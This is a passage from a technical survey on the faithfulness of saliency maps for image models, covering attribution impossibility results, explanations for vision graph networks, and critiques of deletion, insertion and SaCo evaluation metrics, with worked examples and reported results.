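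The theorem covers attempts to infer, from the scores alone, how the output would respond if one input changed within a certain distance of its present value. It assumes that the inputs are continuous, that the baseline lies at least partly outside that distance, and that the set of possible models includes a wide range of piecewise linear functions, as the set of ordinary neural networks does. Under these conditions, no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For any test that uses the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour, the lowest rate of correct answers on models of the first kind and the lowest rate on models of the second kind add up to at most 1, the same total that a coin toss achieves.

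Suppose, for example, that a patch's brightness contributes to the class score separately from everything else, adding 0 when the patch is black and 4 at its actual brightness. With black as the baseline, any complete and linear method must give the patch a score of 4. The patch's score depends only on the contribution at black and at the actual brightness, so it would be 4 whether the contribution was rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at the actual brightness.

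The same case also shows a limit of the theorem. If the question is what happens when the patch turns black, 4 is exactly right. Bilodeau and colleagues' result concerns changes near the image, whereas a test that replaces patches with the baseline measures the effect of a change far from it. The three-way product is the more relevant counterexample for such tests.

The theorem does not apply directly to relevance propagation either. It assumes that a method's scores depend only on the function the model computes, but AttnLRP gives different scores for the two orders of multiplication, which compute the same function. AttnLRP and HiLRP are also far from complete at the pixel level. This doesn't count in their favour, because the value of completeness is itself in doubt.

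The theorem describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets that included images. Scores might still be informative about the networks people use, since a trained classifier is not an arbitrary piecewise linear function. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that a method can work under stronger assumptions, and note that most methods work for linear models. Anyone who relies on the scores therefore needs to say which assumption makes them informative.

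*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different theorem. When inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring patches usually are, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument relies on equally good models that rank the inputs differently, so it is a reason for caution when drawing conclusions about the data from one model's map. It is less of a problem when explaining a single fixed network.

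Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the question instead of the method. For example, to find out whether a classifier depends on a watermark, a researcher can change the watermark in many ways and record the classifier's output. In their experiments, this approach could outperform many of the more elaborate methods.

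## Saliency from networks that treat an image as a graph

In a vision transformer, every token can attend to every other token, so the links in its attention graph differ only in weight. A vision graph network links each patch to a few others, and the patch receives nothing from the rest in that layer. These links are appealing as explanations because a missing link blocks information, but the network links patches by similarity, and a patch can be very similar to its neighbour without influencing it.

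### From patches to a graph

The standard design is ViG, short for Vision GNN (graph neural network), which Han and colleagues introduced in 2022. Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Vision GNNs*, describe how it works. Like the base vision transformer, the model turns an image into 196 patch vectors that include position, and each patch becomes a node. In every layer, the model links each node to its *K* nearest neighbours, the nodes whose vectors point in the most similar directions. It then passes messages along these links. If node *i* has the vector $x_i$ and the neighbours $N(i)$, its new vector is

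$$x_i' = \left[\,x_i,\; \max_{j \in N(i)} (x_j - x_i)\right] W.$$

The maximum applies to each entry separately, the square brackets join two vectors end to end, and $W$ is a learned matrix. A feed-forward network then processes each node on its own. The next layer builds a new graph from the updated vectors. After the last layer, the model averages all the node vectors and passes the result to a classifier, so it needs no class token.

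Suppose a node has the vector (2, 2) and three neighbours, *a* = (2, 2), *b* = (4, 3) and *c* = (3, 4). The differences are (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the entry-by-entry maximum is (2, 2). Neighbour *b* supplies the first entry, *c* supplies the second, and *a* supplies neither. Yet *a* is the most similar neighbour, and a picture of the graph would show its link alongside the other two.

ViG also gives every edge the same weight, as Obadic, Kangin and colleagues (2025) note in *i-WiViG*, so the weights can't serve as even an imperfect measure of importance. Researchers have to compute a score afterwards or train the network to produce one.

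A patch can influence the prediction through the graph's links. Changing the patch's pixels can change which nodes it links to, and therefore what those nodes receive in later layers. Derivatives don't capture this effect, because a very small change to the patch usually leaves the list of neighbours unchanged. Methods that hold the graph fixed miss it too.

Some networks use superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, instead of square patches. Patel and Sahni (2022), in *Exploring Explainability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, divided small images into about 75 superpixels and linked those that touch. Their network learns an attention weight for each link, but the link itself shows only that two superpixels are next to each other.

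### How the graph changes with depth

Chaidos and colleagues measured the links in a 16-layer ViG on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared linked patches by their raw colours and by their vectors in the network, and counted the steps between them on the 14 by 14 grid. They also used modularity, which measures how much more often links stay within the object or within the background than expected by chance.

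| Layers | Colour similarity | Vector similarity | Distance in steps | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 3.5 | 0.236 |
| 7–8 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 5.8 | 0.186 |
| 11–12 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 7.1 | 0.146 |
| 15–16 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 8.9 | 0.088 |

In the early layers, links join nearby patches that look alike. In one picture of several dogs, a patch on a dog's face linked to the same dog's body in layer 2 and to the other dogs' faces in layer 3. By the last layers, linked patches are 8.9 steps apart on average, compared with about 9.3 for two patches picked at random from the grid. Links also cross between object and background much more often than in the early layers.

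Late links can still be meaningful, since the vectors they join are similar. But nodes, like tokens, mix information from layer to layer. If each node has nine neighbours, it can hold content from 10 patches after one layer, 100 after two and all 196 after three. A late link therefore joins two mixtures of patches rather than two individual patches.

Chaidos and colleagues conclude that each edge shows which regions the model treats as relevant. They didn't test this by removing edges, so their measurements describe the graph but don't show what the prediction depends on.

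Chaidos and colleagues repeated the measurements on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs that models often misclassify. Nobody altered the photographs to fool a model, so although they are called adversarial, the results don't show how the graph behaves under a deliberate attack. ViG's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 2.7%. Modularity was 0.095 in the first two layers and 0.030 in the last two, which they interpret as a failure to keep the object separate from the background.

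I would be cautious about that interpretation.

The difference in modularity between ImageNet and ImageNet-A already appears in the first two layers, where the links on both sets have the same average colour similarity and almost the same length. Modularity depends on the size of the object. By the standard definition, if no links crossed the object's boundary, modularity would be about 0.5 for an object covering half the image and 0.18 for one covering a tenth. Smaller objects, or errors in the automatic outlines, could explain part of the difference. Modularity fell by similar proportions on both sets from the first layers to the last, by 63% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNet-A.

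### Heat maps over nodes

The simplest saliency map for a graph network gives each node a score and ignores the edges. Because ViG averages its nodes at the end, class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, suits it well. If the classifier is linear, with weights $w_c$ for class *c*, and $F_u$ is the final vector of node *u* among *N* nodes, then

$$y_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u w_c \cdot F_u + \text{constant},$$

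and each term of the sum is exactly what one node contributes to the class score.

Feng, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *VS-CAM*, found that maps of this kind looked chaotic on ViG, with highlights that did not match the object. They attributed this to a fault in the method. The scores may instead be correct for nodes that have mixed content from all over the image, and the mistake would then be drawing each score at its node's original position.

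Their replacement, VS-CAM, computes a class-dependent number $Q_v$ for each node from the gradients of the class score, and then scores node *u* by its similarity to the others:

$$M_u = \sum_v (F_u \cdot F_v)\, Q_v.$$

A node scores highly if its vector resembles those of nodes with high $Q_v$. The resulting map tends to cover the whole object because nodes on the same object have similar vectors, but a node can resemble an influential node without being influential itself.

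The map is also less class-specific than the formula suggests. If the vectors were taken just before the final averaging, every node would have the same gradient, so $Q_v$ would be the same positive number for all nodes and the map would have the same pattern for every class. Feng and colleagues take their vectors before the last feed-forward network, so differences between classes in their last-layer maps depend on that network.

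The VS-CAM paper tested the maps by multiplying each image by its heat map, which darkens the low-scoring parts, and measuring the fall in confidence. The average fall was 9.01% for VS-CAM and 24.49% for Grad-CAM. The paper left out Grad-CAM on ViG because those maps looked chaotic, so the Grad-CAM figure appears to come from a convolutional network. The measure also favours broad maps, since a map that gave every pixel the maximum score would leave the image unchanged and confidence would not fall.

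Patel and Sahni's comparison of saliency methods on superpixels has a related problem. They removed all nodes with saliency above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and preferred the method that reduced accuracy on handwritten digits the most. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did best. But a method that puts more nodes above the threshold removes more of the image, so it can do best without ranking the nodes any better.

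### Selecting edges

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for a small set of edges that is enough for the prediction. For each input, it learns a mask $M$ over the table of edges $A$. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, write the part of its objective that concerns edges as

$$\min_M \; -\log p_c\big(A \odot \sigma(M)\big),$$

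with a limit on how many edges may stay. Here $p_c$ is the probability of the predicted class, and $\sigma$ squeezes each entry of the mask to between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues object that GNNExplainer pushes the probability up regardless of its original value. If a model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.6 because some edges count against it, GNNExplainer improves its objective by dropping those edges and raising the probability to 0.95. The selected edges then correspond to a more confident prediction than the model made, and they leave out the evidence against the class.

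Gradients can also misstate an edge's effect on the output. An ordinary graph network uses the same edges in every layer. If a message crosses an edge of weight *a* twice, the output might be $5a^2$. At $a = 1$, multiplying the weight by the output's derivative gives 10, but deleting the edge lowers the output by only 5. Wang and colleagues prove that the type of graph network they study is not even locally linear in its edges when it has more than one graph layer. ViG avoids reusing edges in this way by rebuilding its graph, but edges in different layers can still interact.

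GSAT, or graph stochastic attention, builds the selection into training. Miao and colleagues proposed it in 2022. A small network looks at the two nodes an edge joins and outputs a probability $\alpha$ of keeping that edge. During training, the model keeps or drops edges at random with these probabilities, and a penalty pulls every $\alpha$ towards a chosen value *r*:

$$\sum_{\text{edges}} \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{r} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-r}.$$

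The scores of edges that the task needs should rise above *r*, because dropping those edges makes the prediction worse. This may work for a molecule, where a few bonds determine the answer, but an image graph has many redundant edges. Obadic and colleagues found that with *r* = 0.5 on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the scores had a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of only 0.03.

### Relevant walks

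An edge score can't show whether two edges matter only in combination. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, therefore score whole walks, which are sequences of nodes from the first layer to the last. Their method, GNN-LRP, applies relevance propagation but keeps each route separate. If each node held a single number $h$, and $\lambda_{JK}$ were the weight of the edge from *J* to *K*, the rule would be

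$$R_{JKL\ldots} = \frac{\lambda_{JK} h_J}{\sum_{J'} \lambda_{J'K} h_{J'}}\, R_{KL\ldots}$$

If the walk onward from *K* has relevance 8, and *K* collected 3 from node *a* and 1 from node *b*, the walk that starts at *a* receives 6 and the one that starts at *b* receives 2. Unlike attention rollout, this method accounts for the nodes' contents and the class being explained. Summing the relevance of the walks that start at a node gives an ordinary node score.

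Schnake and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, an older convolutional network, by treating each position in its feature maps as a node linked to the positions around it. For a photograph of a teapot, the relevant walks converged on the handle, spout and knob in the fourth block of layers, and on the centre of the pot in the fifth. For a dumbbell, the third and fourth blocks handled the dumbbell separately from the arm holding it, and the fifth combined them near the wrist. A heat map could highlight both the arm and the dumbbell without showing that the network combined them.

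These are two chosen examples, but Schnake and colleagues also tested the scores by adding nodes to an empty graph to raise the output as fast as possible, and by removing nodes from the full graph to change the output as little as possible.

| Method on VGG-16 | Adding (higher is better) | Removing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 7.90 | 11.47 |
| Nodes, gradient times input | 9.46 | 10.02 |
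| Walks, gradient times input | 12.03 | 7.78 |
| Nodes, relevance propagation | 13.18 | 6.67 |
| Walks, relevance propagation (GNN-LRP) | 14.04 | 6.05 |

Walk scores do better than node scores with both gradients and relevance propagation. With relevance propagation the gain is fairly small, much smaller than the gain from switching node scores from gradients to relevance propagation. The nodes are positions partway through the network, so the test doesn't remove pixels.

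Using GNN-LRP on ViG would be hard because nine links per node and 16 layers give about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> walks. One would have to group the walks, as Schnake and colleagues did within the blocks of VGG-16. GNN-LRP can in principle handle a different graph in each layer, but it would still assign a patch no relevance for its effect on which links exist.

### Disjoint windows

Obadic and colleagues designed i-WiViG to make the edges themselves interpretable. Its first two stages process a 256 by 256 image in small windows and keep content from crossing between the final regions, so each of the resulting 64 nodes contains information from only its own square of 32 by 32 pixels. The network then links each node to its nearest neighbours across the whole image and learns a score for every edge, using the same kind of small network as GSAT. The scores weight the messages, so they affect the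 prediction directly. But this last stage has three layers, so information can travel several steps, and an edge may carry content from beyond the two windows it joins.

In place of GSAT's penalty, i-WiViG uses

$$\lambda_G \sum_i \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i) + \lambda_B \sum_i (\alpha_i - B)^2.$$

Obadic and colleagues explain that the first term pushes scores towards 0 or 1, while the second controls how many edges are kept. The scores did spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.35 on SUN397. But with their reported classification settings ($\lambda_G = 0.01$, $\lambda_B = 0.1$, $B = 0.7$), the second term dominates, and the penalty for a single edge is lowest at a score of about 0.72. The formula as printed therefore pulls scores towards a middle value, much as GSAT's does, but far more weakly. This weaker pull may be why the task can separate the edges.

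They tested the scores by insertion, which adds edges to an empty graph from the highest score down, and by deletion, which removes edges in the same order. The table gives the area under each performance curve. RESISC45 contains aerial photographs of 45 kinds of scene, and the Liveability task is to predict from an aerial photograph how pleasant a Dutch neighbourhood is to live in.

| Method | SUN397: insertion / deletion | RESISC45: insertion / deletion | Liveability: insertion / deletion |
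|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.55 / 0.36 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.73 |
| GSAT | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.83 |
| i-WiViG | 0.84 / 0.33 | 0.90 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

Good scores should give a large insertion area and a small deletion area. A random order gives equal areas on average, because inserting 30% of the edges at random leaves the same kind of graph as deleting 70% at random. GSAT's insertion and deletion areas on RESISC45 are both 0.81, as random scores would produce, so its scores did not separate useful edges from useless ones. Its insertion area is fairly high only because the network does well with almost any sample of edges.

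i-WiViG has the widest gap on all three tasks, and the lowest-scoring 60% of its edges hardly affected performance. But each row of the table comes from a separately trained network. GSAT trains its network to cope with randomly missing edges, and i-WiViG's training leads it to rely on some edges much more than others. The table therefore compares pairs of networks and scores, and we can't tell how much of the gap comes from better scores and how much from a network whose edges are easier to rank.

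In example saliency maps for a car park, GNNExplainer and GSAT highlighted vegetation and sports fields, while i-WiViG highlighted cars and paved ground. Obadic and colleagues treat the vegetation as spurious, but the networks behind the first two maps may have used it to make their predictions.

To test whether the disjoint windows matter, they kept the last stage and changed the network that produces the nodes. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area.

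| Encoder | Pixels seen by each node | SUN397 | RESISC45 | Liveability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid ViG | 65,536 (whole image) | 0.28 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| WiGNet | 16,384 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| WiGNet, reduced overlap | 4,096 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| i-WiViG | 1,024 (no overlap) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

On RESISC45, the pyramid version of ViG scores −0.09, so ranking its edges by saliency was worse than ranking them at random. Each of its nodes draws on information from the whole image and probably holds enough to classify the scene without its neighbours. Restricting nodes to smaller regions helps on the two classification tasks, but the benefit of removing the overlap completely is unclear, because WiGNet with reduced overlap beats i-WiViG on two of the three tasks. Obadic and colleagues still prefer i-WiViG because overlapping nodes make the drawn edges hard to interpret.

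Deleting edges this late in the network does not test which pixels matter, because all 64 nodes still enter the final average even with every edge gone, so every part of the image can still contribute to the prediction. A large gap shows that the scores track how much the messages between windows matter. If one window is enough to determine the class, it could have no important edges, and a map of edges would leave it blank.

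### Keeping evidence in its place

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured the effect of a node having seen other parts of the image. They studied vision transformers that explain a prediction by assigning evidence to parts of an object, such as a bird's wing. When they replaced a part's pixels with the average colour, existing models still assigned that part 75–95% of its original evidence. This remaining evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image.

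When the networks received each part alone, accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. Some of that loss could come from the unfamiliar input, but retraining the last layers on isolated parts recovered only some of it.

Their own model, IsoPartFormer, processes each of six parts separately and computes each edge from one pair of parts. The class score is the exact sum of the terms for parts and pairs, so the model, unlike i-WiViG, also accounts for what a part contributes alone. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing a part, compared with at most 0.34 for competing models. The model's average accuracy over 11 datasets was higher than that of the explainable models that mix parts. However, it uses features of the whole image to decide where each part begins and ends, so a part's outline can still depend on pixels outside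 it.

### Self-explaining networks can still mislead

GSAT and i-WiViG belong to a family called self-explaining graph networks, which output an explanation along with each prediction. It is tempting to assume that such explanations are faithful by construction. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested this on molecules and artificial graphs. For a graph *G* and an explanation *E*, they measured unfaithfulness as

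$$1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p(Y \mid G) \,\|\, p(Y \mid E))\big),$$

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of class probabilities. The result is zero if the explanation alone gives the same probabilities as the whole graph.

They then computed the same number for random subgraphs of the same size. On one set of molecules, the network ProtGNN had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, but so did the random subgraphs. On an artificial dataset where one small pattern fully determines the label, another network, PIGNN+P, classified every graph correctly, but its explanations scored 0.50, worse than the 0.42 for random subgraphs. On a different set of molecules, PIGNN+P's explanations scored 0.07, much better than the 0.16 for random subgraphs. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that these explanations may be faithful to the learned examples that the networks compare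 their inputs with, but lose that faithfulness when translated back into nodes and edges.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. Suppose, as is common in image graphs, that either of two edges is enough for the prediction, and the explanation contains one of them. The explanation is sufficient, because keeping only that edge preserves the prediction, but it isn't necessary, because removing that edge doesn't change the prediction.

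They also prove that a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. An injective graph network gives different graphs different representations, so removing any part of a graph changes its representation, and a perfectly faithful explanation gives the reader no indication of what to ignore. The result does not cover self-explaining networks, which select edges in a separate step from prediction. It also does not cover ViG, which is not injective because its maximum discards information, as the three-neighbour example showed.

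*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) identifies a worse failure, in which self-explaining networks reach the best possible accuracy while giving explanations that have nothing to do with how they infer the label. Many such networks can fail this way, and most measures of faithfulness can miss it. This could happen, for example, if the part of the network that selects edges worked out the class itself and passed it on as a code, such as an edge in the top left for "harbour" and one in the bottom right for "airport". The edges would score well on insertion and deletion because the classifier would depend on them, but their positions would be unrelated to where the harbour is in the picture.

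Such a code is easy to produce when every node contains information from the whole image, as in the pyramid version of ViG. It is harder to produce in i-WiViG, where each edge's score starts from two small windows. This difficulty is a better argument for disjoint windows than the insertion and deletion areas are.

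## Removing the highlighted parts: deletion, insertion and comparison of pixel groups

Most of the scores quoted so far come from tests that remove the parts a map highlights and record how the model's confidence changes. In some of these tests, a map of random scores does better than a published method, so it matters how each test works.

### Deletion and insertion step by step

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave deletion and insertion their usual form in *RISE*. They wanted a measure that did not rely on boxes drawn by people.

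Deletion starts by ranking the pixels of an image by saliency. The tester sets the top *N* pixels to a constant value, runs the model and records the probability of the class it originally predicted, then repeats this with the next *N* pixels until none are left. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A small area means the probability fell early, as it should if the ranking is good. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

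The insertion test starts from a blurred image because pixels restored to a plain canvas can form a shape of their own. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the classifier may mistake an oval region for a balloon. Blurring reduces this risk by leaving fewer sharp edges. It doesn't work well for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six methods changed with the fill used for removed pixels.

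As an example, take an image with four patches showing a dog's head, its body, grass and sky. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. Removing the patches in that order lowers the probability to 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the first and last values count half, and the area is

$$0.25 \times (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.30.$$

Petsiuk and colleagues tested their saliency method, RISE, on ImageNet with ResNet50, a convolutional network. They reported a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE dims random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average class score of the images in which it stayed visible. This procedure is close to the tests, which gave RISE an advantage. The comparison also had no random baseline, so we can't tell whether 0.123 is good or poor.

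Step sizes vary widely. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses 224 steps of 224 pixels, and Su and Luo remove 196 patches one at a time, but many tests remove 10% of the image at each step. In a 224 by 224 image, that is about 5,000 pixels, or nearly 20 patches. If the probability falls close to zero within three of these steps, the area under the curve depends on very few measurements, and the order of the patches within each step doesn't affect it.

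### Only the order counts, and mostly the top of it

Deletion and insertion test only the weakest of the four claims that can be made from a saliency map, that parts with higher scores have more influence. Both metrics use the scores only to rank the pixels. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, demonstrated this by rescaling one saliency map of a bird so that its highlights became increasingly concentrated. The four versions looked very different, but the areas under their deletion and insertion curves were the same because the order of the pixels never changed.

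The tests are also cumulative, so the effect of a low-ranked part is measured on an image that has already lost everything ranked above it. In the four-patch example, the sky is removed after the dog and the grass, and its only measured effect is a fall in probability from 0.05 to 0. If removing the sky from the intact image would lower the probability by 0.20, the curve would not show it.

Errors near the bottom of the ranking therefore change the area very little. If the probability is 0.08 when only the grass remains, swapping the grass and the sky in the ranking raises the area from 0.300 to 0.308. If the probability is 0.50 with only the body missing, swapping the head and the body lowers the area from 0.300 to 0.275, more than three times as large a change. Wu and colleagues saw an extreme case in a photograph of a linnet, a small finch. With each of three maps, one of them random,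 removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the base vision transformer's confidence by more than 0.9, and it stayed down. The other 70% of each ranking had almost no effect on the result.

Measuring the effect in probabilities adds to the distortion. If only two classes are plausible and the top class leads by 8 logits, its probability is 0.9997. Removing half of that lead lowers the probability to 0.98, and removing the other half lowers it to 0.50, so the first half of the evidence looks nearly irrelevant only because it was removed first.

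A ranking can also have a good area without finding the best set of patches of a given size. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove that the ranking with the best area gives the best set at every size if these best sets are nested, meaning that the best pair contains the best single patch, the best triple contains the best pair, and so on. This holds when the patches contribute separately to the output, but it can fail when they interact. Suppose patch *a* alone gives a probability of 0.50, and *b* or *c* alone gives 0.10. Together, *b* and *c* give 0.90, *a* with either of them gives 0.55, and all three give 0.95. Averaging the values after each insertion, the order *a*, *b*, *c* scores

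$$\frac{0.50 + 0.55 + 0.95}{3} = 0.67,$$

while the order *b*, *c*, *a* scores 0.65. The test prefers the map with *a* at the top, although someone who wanted the two patches that best support the prediction would need *b* and *c*.

Both tests follow the score of a single class, so they can't check an explanation of why the model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that can. Given a map meant to explain why the model chose class *B* over class *A*, the test removes the highlighted regions in steps of 10% and measures the area under the curve of *A*'s probability minus *B*'s. If the map highlights what separates the two classes, removing those regions should raise this difference quickly.

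### Can a removal curve test the sizes of the scores?

Gomez and colleagues tried to make removal tests sensitive to the sizes of the saliency scores. They called a map calibrated if a part with twice the saliency of another has twice the effect on the class score. They measured this by removing regions in order of saliency, recording the fall in the class score at each step, and computing the linear correlation between these falls and the saliency of the regions removed. They did the same for insertion.

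On photographs of birds, six kinds of saliency map for ResNet50 had deletion correlations between 0.31 and 0.57, but insertion correlations between −0.12 and −0.04. Gomez and colleagues concluded from the insertion results that the scores reflected the regions' effects about as poorly as random values would.

The positive deletion correlations may not mean much either. Deletion removes the regions with the highest saliency first, and if losing a few regions is enough to ruin the image, the largest drops in confidence also come first. Even a random map could then get a positive correlation. Insertion could have the opposite bias if most of the confidence returns only near the end, when the regions being restored have low saliency. These biases would explain why the two correlations had opposite signs for the same maps, but Gomez and colleagues didn't report a random baseline that could confirm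 this.

### Random maps that score well

A random map contains no information about the model, so it should score lower on a useful test than any method that works. Wu and colleagues checked four older measures on ten saliency methods. They used the base and large vision transformers and DeiT-Base, with images from ImageNet and two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three measures removed the highest-scoring pixels first and recorded the fall in accuracy, probability or log-probability. The fourth removed the lowest-scoring pixels first. On these measures, random maps sometimes scored better than published methods, including Chefer and colleagues' combination of relevance and gradients.

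On all three datasets, integrated gradients was the best of the ten methods when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and the worst when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. Wu and colleagues regard this as a sign that the measures are inconsistent.

The shape of the holes could explain both results. Wu and colleagues' random map gives every pixel its own score, so removing a tenth of the pixels takes about 26 of the 256 pixels in every patch. A map built from patch scores removes about 20 whole patches and leaves most of the others intact. If scattered holes do more damage than solid ones, a random map will do well when a fast fall counts as success. Integrated gradients also scores individual pixels, often in a speckled pattern, so it would damage the image quickly whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. It would then score very well on three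 measures and very badly on the fourth. Shuffling the scores of whole patches would give a fairer baseline for a patch-based map.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) discusses another test in which the shape of the removed area clearly matters. The test crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the top-scoring pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A random map's top pixels are scattered across the image, so the rectangle covers nearly the whole picture and the prediction should usually stay the same. The test clearly separated random maps from real methods on a vision transformer but not on the other models.

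The problem also occurs when whole patches are removed instead of scattered pixels. Poolpol and colleagues tested maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, removing patches in steps of 5%. When they filled the patches with black, the random map had a deletion area of 0.355, and six gradient-based maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358. The black patches apparently did so much damage that the order of removal hardly mattered.

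They then hid patches from the model's attention instead, and the random map's area rose to 0.512. Last-layer attention and rollout scored lower, at 0.407 and 0.413, so both contained information about what the model used. Rollout, which traces attention through every layer, had no advantage over last-layer attention. The insertion results support this less firmly. Attention scored 0.562 and rollout 0.565, against 0.505 for the random map, but with only 116 test scans the 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

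A random baseline has to come from the same model as the map. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of semiconductor wafer defects, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.486 on ResNet, against 0.498 for random pixels. On DenseNet, another convolutional network, Grad-CAM was worse than random, at 0.544 against 0.508. Rollout scored 0.221, far below its random baseline of 0.480. The baselines suggest that these Grad-CAM maps contained almost no usable ranking, though their scores alone would look only mediocre. These results come from one trained copy of each network and 198 images.

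### Subtracting one curve from the other

*Poly-CAM* deals with part of the random-baseline problem by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. Apart from what replaces the removed pixels, this is the same as Su and Luo's measure, which compares removing the lowest-scoring patches first with removing the highest-scoring first. Removing the lowest-scoring patches first produces the same images as insertion, in the opposite order.

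As with graph edges, a random order gives equal areas under both curves on average, so a random map's expected score is zero. This is why random maps scored close to zero in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues and by Ayyar and colleagues. Subtracting one area from the other also removes much of the advantage of scattered holes, because they make both curves fall faster.

Taking the difference between the two curves doesn't remove their other faults. Both are still cumulative and don't reflect the sizes of the scores. A single difference can also hide where a method succeeds, as it did when BiCAM beat AGCAM overall but not at finding the most important patches.

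*Poly-CAM* warns that these measures should never replace looking at the map, which it calls the "golden standard" for comparing methods. Looking at a map tests only its plausibility, but the measures alone can also be badly misleading. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes Fake-CAM, an absurdly wrong map from Poppi and colleagues that beat leading methods on existing measures.

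### Comparing groups of pixels

Wu and colleagues designed the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), a test that avoids cumulative removal and makes some use of the sizes of the scores.

SaCo sorts the pixels by saliency and divides them into *K* groups of equal size, usually ten. The saliency $s_i$ of group *i* is the sum of its pixels' scores. SaCo then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the others intact, and records the fall $\Delta_i$ in the probability of the predicted class.

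SaCo then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher saliency causes at least as large a fall as the other, the difference between their saliencies counts in the map's favour. If it causes a smaller fall, the difference counts against the map. Dividing by the total of all the differences gives

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} |w_{ij}|}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} s_i - s_j & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \Delta_j \\ -(s_i - s_j) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

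with the groups numbered from the highest saliency to the lowest. *F* is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is in the wrong order.

Take three groups with saliencies of 6, 3 and 1, which lower the confidence by 0.30, 0.40 and 0.05.

| Pair | Difference in saliency | Falls in confidence | Right order? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 3 | 0.30 and 0.40 | No | −3 |
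| 6 and 1 | 5 | 0.30 and 0.05 | Yes | +5 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.40 and 0.05 | Yes | +2 |

The coefficient is

$$F = \frac{5 + 2 - 3}{10} = 0.4.$$

*F* is easier to interpret when converted to the share of the total saliency difference that belongs to pairs in the right order, which is $(1 + F)/2$. Here, that share is 7 of the 10 points. A random map should get half of the total right on average, which gives an *F* of zero. Wu and colleagues' random maps scored close to zero on all three datasets.

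That result is reassuring, but it follows from the symmetry of the formula. Any measure that adds points for a correct pair and subtracts them for a wrong one would pass, including an ordinary rank correlation, so passing doesn't show that SaCo distinguishes well between real methods.

Wu and colleagues also used SaCo and each older measure to rank images by how well each explanation did on them. SaCo's correlations with the older measures were only 0.18 to 0.22, while the older measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo measures something the others miss. This may well be right, since removing groups separately is a different intervention from removing them cumulatively. But a noisy measure would also have low correlations with the others, so these figures can't show which measure is more accurate.

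### How attention maps do on this test

On the linnet photograph, SaCo distinguished three maps that cumulative removal had rated about equally. For Chefer and colleagues' relevance method, the effect of each pixel group closely followed its saliency. In the raw attention map, the third to sixth groups had almost no effect on the prediction, possibly because the map highlighted irrelevant objects and background. In the random map, all the groups had similar effects, and the map's coefficient was close to zero.

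Wu and colleagues then tested which components make an attention-based map more faithful. The table gives averages over the three transformers on ImageNet, using ten pixel groups. The last column, computed from *F*, is the share of saliency differences in the right order.

| Map | *F* | Share in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.18 | 59% |
| Attention from all layers (rollout) | 0.25 | 62% |
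| Last-layer attention with gradients | 0.38 | 69% |
| Attention from all layers with gradients | 0.46 | 73% |

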